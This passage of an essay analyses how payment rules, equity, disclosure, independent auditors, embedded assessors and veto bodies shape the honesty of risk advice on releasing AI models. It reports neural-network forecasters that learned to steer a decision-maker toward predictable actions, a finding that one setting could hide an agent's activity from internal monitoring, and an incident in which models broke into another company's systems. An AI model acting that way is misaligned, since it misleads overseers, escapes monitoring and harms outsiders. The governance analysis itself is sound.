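Shares require the firm to put a value on every outcome. Hudson, who is mainly concerned with AI forecasters, objects that this is often difficult, and that some outcomes may change what the decision-maker wants or is able to report. The alternative is to consult at least two forecasters and pay each one their own score minus the average score of the others, so that the payments add up to zero.

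In the earlier example, the two projects have chances of 0.50 and 0.25. For each project, the firm believes the more favourable forecast. If one forecaster reports a chance of 0.20 for the better project and the other reports the true 0.50, the firm still chooses the better project. The liar scores −0.92 and the honest forecaster −0.69, so the liar pays the other 0.22. If both lie, either can collect that 0.22 by switching to the truth. Steering the firm towards a predictable project no longer helps, because it raises both scores equally and leaves the payment between the forecasters unchanged.

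Hudson proves that the firm then learns the truth about the best action and takes it without having to choose at random. He also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike and all forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this. A firm that also wants honest forecasts about some of the alternatives can randomise among those it is willing to try, so it never has to risk a catastrophic one.

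Most of these proofs assume that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities. Beyond the theory, the evidence is a simulation in which Hudson trained small neural networks to forecast eight outcomes for each of eight actions. Networks trained to maximise their own accuracy learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With the zero-sum payments, both accuracy across all the actions and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

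The scheme also does not solve Good's original problem. Two over-eager advisers would each still gain 0.80 from releasing a product with a 0.60 chance of success. An adviser who claimed 0.75 to secure the release would pay an honest rival 0.0225k under the quadratic score, the same amount an adviser working alone would lose by telling that lie. The firm would have to cancel the private payoffs as well.

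### Who decides whether the release failed?

Every rule so far pays according to what happened, and someone has to say what happened. The adviser may write the review after launch, or the reviewer may rely on the adviser's original report to define success. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, calculates how much of this an honest payment rule can withstand. Let γ be the amount by which honesty beats the best lie when the verdict is independent, and D the adviser's outside interest in the decision. Let ε be how far the adviser's own report can shift the probabilities of the possible verdicts, and M how much the payment can vary with the verdict. Honest advice survives if

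γ > D + 2Mε.

With γ = 1, M = 10 and ε = 0.02, the right-hand term takes up 0.4 of the margin, so the rule can withstand an outside interest of up to 0.6. If ε rises to 0.05, the term takes up the whole margin. Multiplying all the payments by ten does not restore it, because γ and M grow by the same factor. Higher pay can therefore outweigh the adviser's stake in the decision, but it cannot offset the adviser's influence over the reviewer.

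### Rare failures, large losses and the public

Payment rules become extremely expensive when failures are rare. Suppose the adviser in the earlier example knows that the chance of success is 99.8 per cent and is tempted to report 99.925. Overstating the probability by 0.00125 costs the adviser about 1.6 millionths of k under the quadratic rule, so k would have to be £640 million to outweigh a private gain of £1,000 from the release.

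Good's logarithmic rule does far better because it depends on the ratio between two small probabilities of failure rather than their difference. It needs a scale, a, of about £1.4 million. Even so, an honest adviser whose product failed would receive £8.7 million less than one whose product worked, and no ordinary employee could pay that. The firm could add £8.7 million to every payment so that nobody owed it money, but it would then pay that sum to almost every adviser who recommended a release.

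The same limit applies to shares. A one per cent share of the firm's result gives the adviser a gain of £100,000 or a loss of £300,000. If the adviser can afford to lose only £100,000, limited liability cuts the share's ratio of loss to gain to 1 and the threshold to 0.50. The firm could reduce the share to a third of one per cent, so that the adviser could bear the whole loss. But a share that small would count for little relative to the private payoffs, and the over-eager adviser's threshold would be only 0.46.

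The rules also serve the interests of whoever writes them. When a failure costs outsiders 1,200, shares still move every adviser towards the firm's 0.75 rather than the public's 0.94. The firm could charge the over-eager adviser an extra 29 for a failure, giving a ratio of 15, the same as the public's, but it would have to want that result.

Boutilier's rule can remove a protection that outsiders already have. An over-eager adviser who feels 1 per cent of outsiders' loss has a threshold of 0.87. The rule treats that concern as one more private payoff, so to cancel it, the firm would pay the adviser an extra 12 after a failure. The rule would also correct the over-cautious adviser, although everyone taken together did better with that adviser's uncorrected advice than with advice that served the firm perfectly.

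## Which organisational changes reduce the conflict?

A payment rule needs an outcome to pay on and an adviser who can afford to lose money, so it works poorly for rare disasters. A firm can instead change what the adviser owns, disclose the adviser's interests, have someone else check the advice, or give another body the power to stop a release.

### Cash in place of shares

The 2024 essay against paying risk evaluators in equity proposed cash instead. A fixed salary is the same whether a product works, fails or never leaves the laboratory, so it adds nothing to the adviser's v or l. The adviser's other gains and losses then determine the ratio, however small they are. Suppose the adviser would lose 0.9 in professional standing from a failure and gain 0.1 from a success. The ratio is 9 and the threshold 0.90, the same as for the over-cautious adviser, whose stakes are ten times as large.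 If the adviser would also lose 0.5 by advising a hold, because their manager resents holds, the ratio becomes (0.9 − 0.5)/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.67, and the threshold drops to 0.40.

Flat pay therefore makes slanted advice less worth giving, though it doesn't bring the adviser's threshold into line with the firm's. The over-cautious adviser with v = 1 and l = 9, who found giving bad advice as unpleasant as a loss of 0.3, still advised against products the firm should release if their p was below 0.87. With stakes a tenth of that size, slanting the advice on such a product saves the adviser at most 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. This is less than 0.3, so the adviser is honest about all of them.

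The table applies the change to the safety adviser from the earlier example, who owns shares, fears blame for a failure, cares about the people it would harm, and loses influence by urging a hold. A firm that counts half of outsiders' losses has a threshold of 0.90.

| Change to the safety adviser's job | Loss-to-gain ratio | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150/20 = 7.5 | 0.88 |
| Cash in place of shares | 120/10 = 12 | 0.92 |
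| Shares, but no loss of influence for urging a hold | 160/10 = 16 | 0.94 |
| Cash, and no loss of influence | 130/0 | Never recommends release |
| Cash, no loss of influence, and credit worth 10 for a success | 130/10 = 13 | 0.93 |

Cash alone moves this adviser from slightly too eager to slightly too cautious. If the company also stops sidelining people who urge a hold, the adviser has nothing to gain from a successful release and will never recommend releasing, which is an extreme form of Good's original problem. The company can correct this by giving evaluators some credit for releases that turn out well.

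Replacing shares with cash can make an adviser less cautious. If the same adviser had no concern for others, their ratio would be 50/20, or 2.5, with shares and 20/10, or 2, without them. Removing the shares would lower the threshold from 0.71 to 0.67, because the shares had moved it closer to the shareholders' 0.75.

The evidence for paying advisers in cash instead of shares is indirect. In Cole and colleagues' experiment, loan officers rated applicants more favourably when they earned a bonus for approvals, so removing such a payoff should help. But Chen and Gesche's advisers kept recommending the risky lottery after their bonus ended. Switching a long-standing employee from shares to cash may therefore reduce the conflict less than hiring someone who never had the shares, and the employee would still have a payoff from any shares they already own.

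Paying risk evaluators in cash instead of shares need not cost much. A company that gives 50 evaluators $600,000 of shares each a year would need $30 million a year in cash to replace the shares. It would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator. The hardest and most important cases are the chief executive and other senior managers, who make the release decision and usually own far more shares than the evaluators do.

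### Arguments for leaving evaluators with shares

Equity can make an evaluator's warnings more credible, but it also makes them less frequent. Its defenders argue that colleagues have good reason to believe evaluators who call for a hold that will cost them money. The models of slanted advice support this up to a point, since "hold" is worse news from an eager adviser than from a cautious one, but only because the eager adviser says it less often. If all values of p are equally likely and the adviser's threshold is 0.50, a firm with a threshold of 0.90 gets no warning about the 40 per cent of products with a p between 0.50 and 0.90.

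Supporters of paying advisers in cash reply that a company should act on the estimated risk, preferably by rules it has already set, and not on how much money the adviser stands to lose by giving the estimate. Those who defend giving advisers a stake agree that this would be ideal but doubt that companies work that way. A warning that costs the adviser money is an even weaker signal outside the company. Many people assume that AI companies talk about danger to make their products sound impressive, so they can't tell whether an employee gains or loses by giving a warning, and it is easier to explain to them that the employee has no stake.

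Another argument for equity is that evaluators who are paid like everyone else remain ordinary colleagues, and the rest of the staff may accept an expensive decision more readily from them than from a separate group with separate pay. How much this matters depends on what usually goes wrong. Paying evaluators in cash may help if they fail to raise the alarm, but if they raise it and the company ignores them, cash won't help and could make things slightly worse.

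Some employees intend to give their shares to charity. This weakens the personal motive, but they still want the price to rise, since a charity can do more with a larger gift.

### How banks pay their risk controllers

Banks employ people to check the risks that traders take, and a risk controller whose bonus depends on a trading desk's profits has a reason to approve its trades. In April 2009, the forum that became the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, published principles for pay at large financial firms. Under these principles, risk control staff must be independent and have appropriate authority, and their pay must not depend on the business areas they oversee. The board of directors must oversee the pay system, and the chief executive and management should not primarily control it. In September, the Financial Stability Board added standards that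 called for a board committee on pay.

The rule takes the desk's profits out of the controller's v and l, but can leave in a bonus or shares that depend on the whole bank's results. This is a reasonable compromise where one desk is a small part of the business. At an AI company that sells little besides its models, the business under review is almost the whole company, so the company would have to avoid paying evaluators in its own shares to get the same protection.

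The provision on who controls pay may matter as much. A manager who is keen to launch and also sets the evaluators' bonuses can cut those bonuses if they advise a hold, whether the bonuses are paid in cash or shares. The principles record what regulators thought banks should do after the crisis, and are not evidence that controllers gave better advice afterwards.

### Telling the firm about the conflict

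Disclosure lets the firm know v and l but does not change them. In theory this helps, because a firm that knows the adviser's threshold can allow for it. But Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can make advice worse and that people do not discount the advice enough.

Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in detail. The 147 participants were students, some of whom acted as advisers and could examine jars of coins closely. The others were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion, and earned money for guessing the value accurately. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. In two other groups, they earned more when the guess was too high, and in one of these the estimator could read about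 this incentive in a bold note under the suggestion. Advisers also wrote down their own best estimates, which earned them money if accurate. The six jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
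| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Suggestions rose by $4, but estimators discounted them by only about $2.50 more, which was too little to offset the worse advice. The estimators made larger errors and earned less, although the fall in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

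The average guess under disclosure was almost exactly right partly by luck. People tended to undervalue the jars, so exaggerated advice pushed the average towards the truth, but individual guesses were widely scattered. A second experiment, with 261 people estimating house prices, avoided this problem by giving them much better information. The houses had sold for about $190,400 on average. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $255,394. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict.

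Advisers might exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict for two reasons. They may expect the listener to discount the advice and inflate it to compensate, or they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned, which is called moral licensing. In the release example, moral licensing would weaken the discomfort that kept the adviser with small stakes honest. If disclosure cuts that discomfort from 0.3 to 0.05, an adviser who would have recommended every product with p above 0.75 will now advise against those with p between 0.75 and 0.85.

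Disclosure can also pressure the listener to follow the advice. In another of their experiments, people chose between two dice games, one worth more than twice as much as the other. Some advisers would win a prize only if the listener picked the worse game. When these advisers recommended the worse game, 52 per cent of listeners chose it if they did not know about the prize, and 81 per cent chose it if the adviser had disclosed the prize. Disclosure made listeners trust the advice less, but they felt awkward about rejecting it because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. They were less likely to comply when they chose in private, had time to think, or learned of the conflict from someone else. A firm could have someone other than the adviser declare the adviser's interests, and make the decision when the adviser is not in the room.

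### Disclosure with penalties

Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, asked whether penalties would change these results. They paired 202 students as advisers and investors. The adviser knew that a hidden number lay between 26 and 50, so the honest estimate was 38, while the investor knew only that it lay between 1 and 100. Investors could stake money on their guess, doubling it if they came within 10 of the number and losing half of it otherwise. The adviser's bonus rose with the investor's guess but was zero if the investor staked nothing.

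In some sessions, investors could choose, before learning the result, to have a bad adviser fined 25 points. Choosing the fine cost the investor 10 points if the bet failed, and the investor got no refund. The table shows how far the advice was from 38 on average and what investors earned.

| | Average distance from honest advice | Investor's earnings in points |
|---|---|---|
| Neither disclosure nor penalties | 20 | 93 |
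| Penalties only | 20 | 102 |
| Disclosure only | 15 | 112 |
| Disclosure and penalties | 10 | 134 |

The fall from 20 to 15 with disclosure alone could have been due to chance, but disclosure and penalties together clearly improved the advice. Only 15 per cent of the investors who knew about the conflict chose the penalty, so even an adviser certain to give bad advice would have expected a fine of less than 4 points. That is about what the adviser could earn by raising the investor's guess by 9. The threat of a penalty seems to have improved the advice more than the expected fine would predict.

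Disclosure probably did no harm here because investors could walk away. When no penalty was available, 22 per cent of those who knew of the conflict staked nothing, compared with none of those who did not know. An adviser who is too eager to release faces a similar risk, since a suspicious firm may hold the release. An over-cautious adviser wants the firm to hold, and so does not face this risk.

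Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that the penalties were unrealistically accurate. Advisers knew the true range, so those who went outside it were lying, and the system fined them automatically if an investor had requested it. Cain and Banker argue that most biased doctors believe their own advice and that patients can rarely prove otherwise. Church and Kuang acknowledge that penalties would have less force where bad luck could explain bad advice. Bad luck can usually explain bad release advice, so disclosure and penalties are likely to work best for things a firm can check, such as whether the adviser left out a test result.

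People also discounted slanted advice better when they saw neutral advice beside it. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, the comparison helped only if both advisers' interests were disclosed, the slant was obvious, and people received both opinions at the same time. A firm that wants such a comparison has to find a neutral adviser.

### Changing who hires the assessor

An outside auditor owns no shares in the firm but may depend on it for work. Suppose an auditor gains 1 in reputation by passing a product that works and loses 9 by passing one that fails. If the firm chooses its auditors, an auditor who recommends a hold may also lose future contracts worth 5. The auditor's ratio is then (9 − 5)/(1 + 5), or 0.67, and the threshold is 0.40. If someone else chooses and pays the auditor, recommending a hold no longer puts those contracts at risk, and the threshold rises to 0.90.

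*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial of this kind of change in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to have environmental audits, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. The trial included 473 plants, 233 of which entered a new system, according to 3ie, an organisation that promotes the evaluation of development policies. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to those 233 plants and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy (3ie, 2019).

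Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Auditors in the new system reported more truthfully and were much less likely to pass a plant that broke the limit. The plants then cut their pollution, which shows that better advice changed what the firms did.

The strongest evidence for any of the organisational remedies comes from a two-year randomised trial with real auditors. But the new system in the trial changed several payoffs at once. Random assignment and central payment removed the reward for pleasing the plant, repeat measurements made lying riskier, and the bonus rewarded accuracy. Comparing the old and new systems doesn't show how much each part contributed, so a firm that copied only the central payment might get a smaller improvement.

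Pollution is also easier to check than the risk of a disaster. A second team can measure the same chimney and find out whether the first team reported its reading honestly. A second team can also rerun an AI model's safety tests and catch someone who misreported a score, but it can't measure the probability that the model will cause a catastrophe. A release recommendation depends largely on estimating that probability from the test scores, and the second team can only offer another opinion on that estimate.

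### Who would pay an AI auditor?

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors check AI companies' claims about safety and security, with access to confidential information. They don't regard a company's internal audit department as independent enough, even if it is separate from the product teams. They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit. Other members of the team could own shares if they disclosed them, because so many experts hold shares in AI companies that a complete ban could leave too few auditors. Only a few hundred people work full-time for organisations that specialise in assessing the safety of frontier AI.

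An auditor's fee should not depend on the findings, but Brundage and colleagues recognise that this is not enough, since an auditor may still hope for more work or continued access. Under rules in other fields, an auditor counts as too dependent on a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. Such a limit would be difficult to apply to frontier AI because there are so few clients. An auditor that worked only for five companies, each paying the same amount, would get 20 per cent of its fees from each.

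Brundage and colleagues list several other possible payers: insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers, or an industry-wide levy. Of these, the regulator's pool is closest to the Gujarat system. They think insurers deserve particular attention because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But an insurer's financial interest stops at the policy limit. If a policy pays at most 300, the insurer loses the same 300 whether a failure costs 1,500 or 12,300 in total. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a single model, but in January 2026 they called for progress on alternatives by the end of the year.

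*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) concentrates on what assessors can see. An embedded assessor works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. In March 2026, one person from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitored AI agents working inside the company. METR found that changing one software setting could remove an agent's activity from the monitoring altogether, which would have been hard to discover from outside. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which its models had broken into another company's systems. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded assessors.

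The paper bars significant commercial ties and any payment that depends on the findings, but its seven design questions do not include who should pay. Even an assessor with outside funding depends on the company for access. If the company can end the arrangement after an unfavourable report, the assessor faces something like the hold penalty of 5. Charnock and colleagues would reduce this risk by fixing access rights in advance, keeping assessors in place continuously, and having them publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Under their proposal, companies could redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding just for being unfavourable. The OpenAI investigation did not meet this standard, since OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information.

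Keeping assessors at a company permanently creates a different conflict, because they may grow close to the people they assess or hope to work for them. The paper suggests rotating assessors and making them wait before taking a job at the company. Both measures are difficult in such a small field, because each new assessor has to learn the company's systems and some experts will refuse work that limits their next job.

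The law has begun to require outside checks, but it hasn't solved this problem. Charnock and colleagues quote an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large AI developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit". As worded, the law leaves the developer to hire its own auditor, much as the plants in Gujarat's control group did. The audit also covers compliance with the law, which is a narrower question than whether to release a model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use independent external evaluators, but signing is voluntary, and Brundage and colleagues note that the requirement depends on the companies finding qualified evaluators.

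### The power to stop a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a foundation committee, can halt a release, so management does not make the final decision to release a product. Suppose management would release a product if p were above 0.75, but a committee that counts all outsiders' losses would do so only if p were above 0.94. If the committee knows p, its veto raises the company's effective threshold to 0.94. A veto cannot correct over-caution, because it does not let the committee release a product that management has held.

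The committee also needs good information. Suppose it hears only "release" or "hold" from an adviser whose only stake is shares, which gives a threshold of 0.75. If all values of p are equally likely, p averages 0.875 when the adviser says "release". That is below 0.94, so the committee should block every release the adviser recommends. In practice it would probably come to trust the adviser and rarely use its veto. To use the veto well, it needs either evidence of its own or an adviser with a threshold of at least 0.875. Charnock and colleagues would let embedded assessors take serious or unresolved concerns to an oversight body such as this committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would give it a source of information that management does not control.

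A veto is also less useful if the people who hold it have a second role in the company. A committee member who also sits on the board may hear the commercial case for a launch at one meeting and judge its safety at the next, and will have to face fellow directors if the committee delays it. If every member were a director, people with the same interests would review the launch twice.

Anthropic's trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, so the share price doesn't enter their v and l. But as with an adviser on flat pay, smaller things such as reputation and friendship may then determine their choices. Their power to appoint most of the directors is a slow way to influence a release, because replacing directors would take much longer than launching a model. The power may still have some effect before it is used, if directors know that the trustees could replace them. That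 effect will be weaker if Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

OpenAI's committee has more direct power over a single release, while Anthropic's trust has more influence over who runs the company. Neither arrangement changes the payoffs of the employees who write the risk assessments.

### Criteria fixed beforehand

A company can decide in advance which test results would rule out a release. The adviser then reports the results and has less room to apply their own threshold. The company is also less tempted to lower the standard when it does not yet know which launch the standard will delay.

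The team then has an incentive to influence the test results. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of passing a safety test on any one run. If the team can run the test five times and report the best result, the chance of a pass rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of just confirming results on measures the company selected. They also say that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds information without a good reason, much as the firm in the earlier example treated a missing test result as bad news.

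Someone also has to keep the criteria in force. Anthropic published three further versions of its safety policy between April and July 2026. A company may have good reasons to revise its rules as it learns more, but a rule that management can rewrite shortly before a launch restrains it very little. Giving an outside body a say over changes would make the rules harder to weaken, but mistaken rules would also take longer to correct.

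Brundage and colleagues also propose that an auditor's approval lapse automatically when a system changes in an important way. Normally an adviser who wants a hold must ask for one and take the blame for the delay. If approval has already lapsed, the people who want a release must make the case for it, and the adviser can avoid the hold penalty by saying nothing. Companies and auditors would still have to agree on which changes count as important.

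### Protecting people who give warnings

Protection against retaliation reduces the penalty for urging a hold. The earlier adviser with shares had a threshold of 0.50 with a penalty of 10. Halving the penalty gives a ratio of 25/15 and raises the threshold to 0.63. Removing it raises the threshold only to 0.75, the same as the shareholders', which still gives no weight to harm to anyone else.

Since no rule can stop colleagues from quietly sidelining someone, protection works best for disclosures of fact, such as a concealed test result.

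A stronger measure is to pay employees for warnings. Brundage and colleagues include whistleblower bounties among the ways to find out whether a company has hidden information from its auditors. The bounty would have to cover the fall in the value of the employee's own shares, $100,000 in the earlier example, and any damage to their career. A large bounty may attract weak or false claims, so whoever pays it must be able to check the evidence.

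Outside assessors need protection too, because a company that dislikes their findings may threaten to sue. Charnock and colleagues suggest a contract in which the company promises not to take legal action over good-faith testing within the agreed limits. The contract should also preserve the assessors' legal right to blow the whistle, so that they can take concerns outside the company if its own channels fail.
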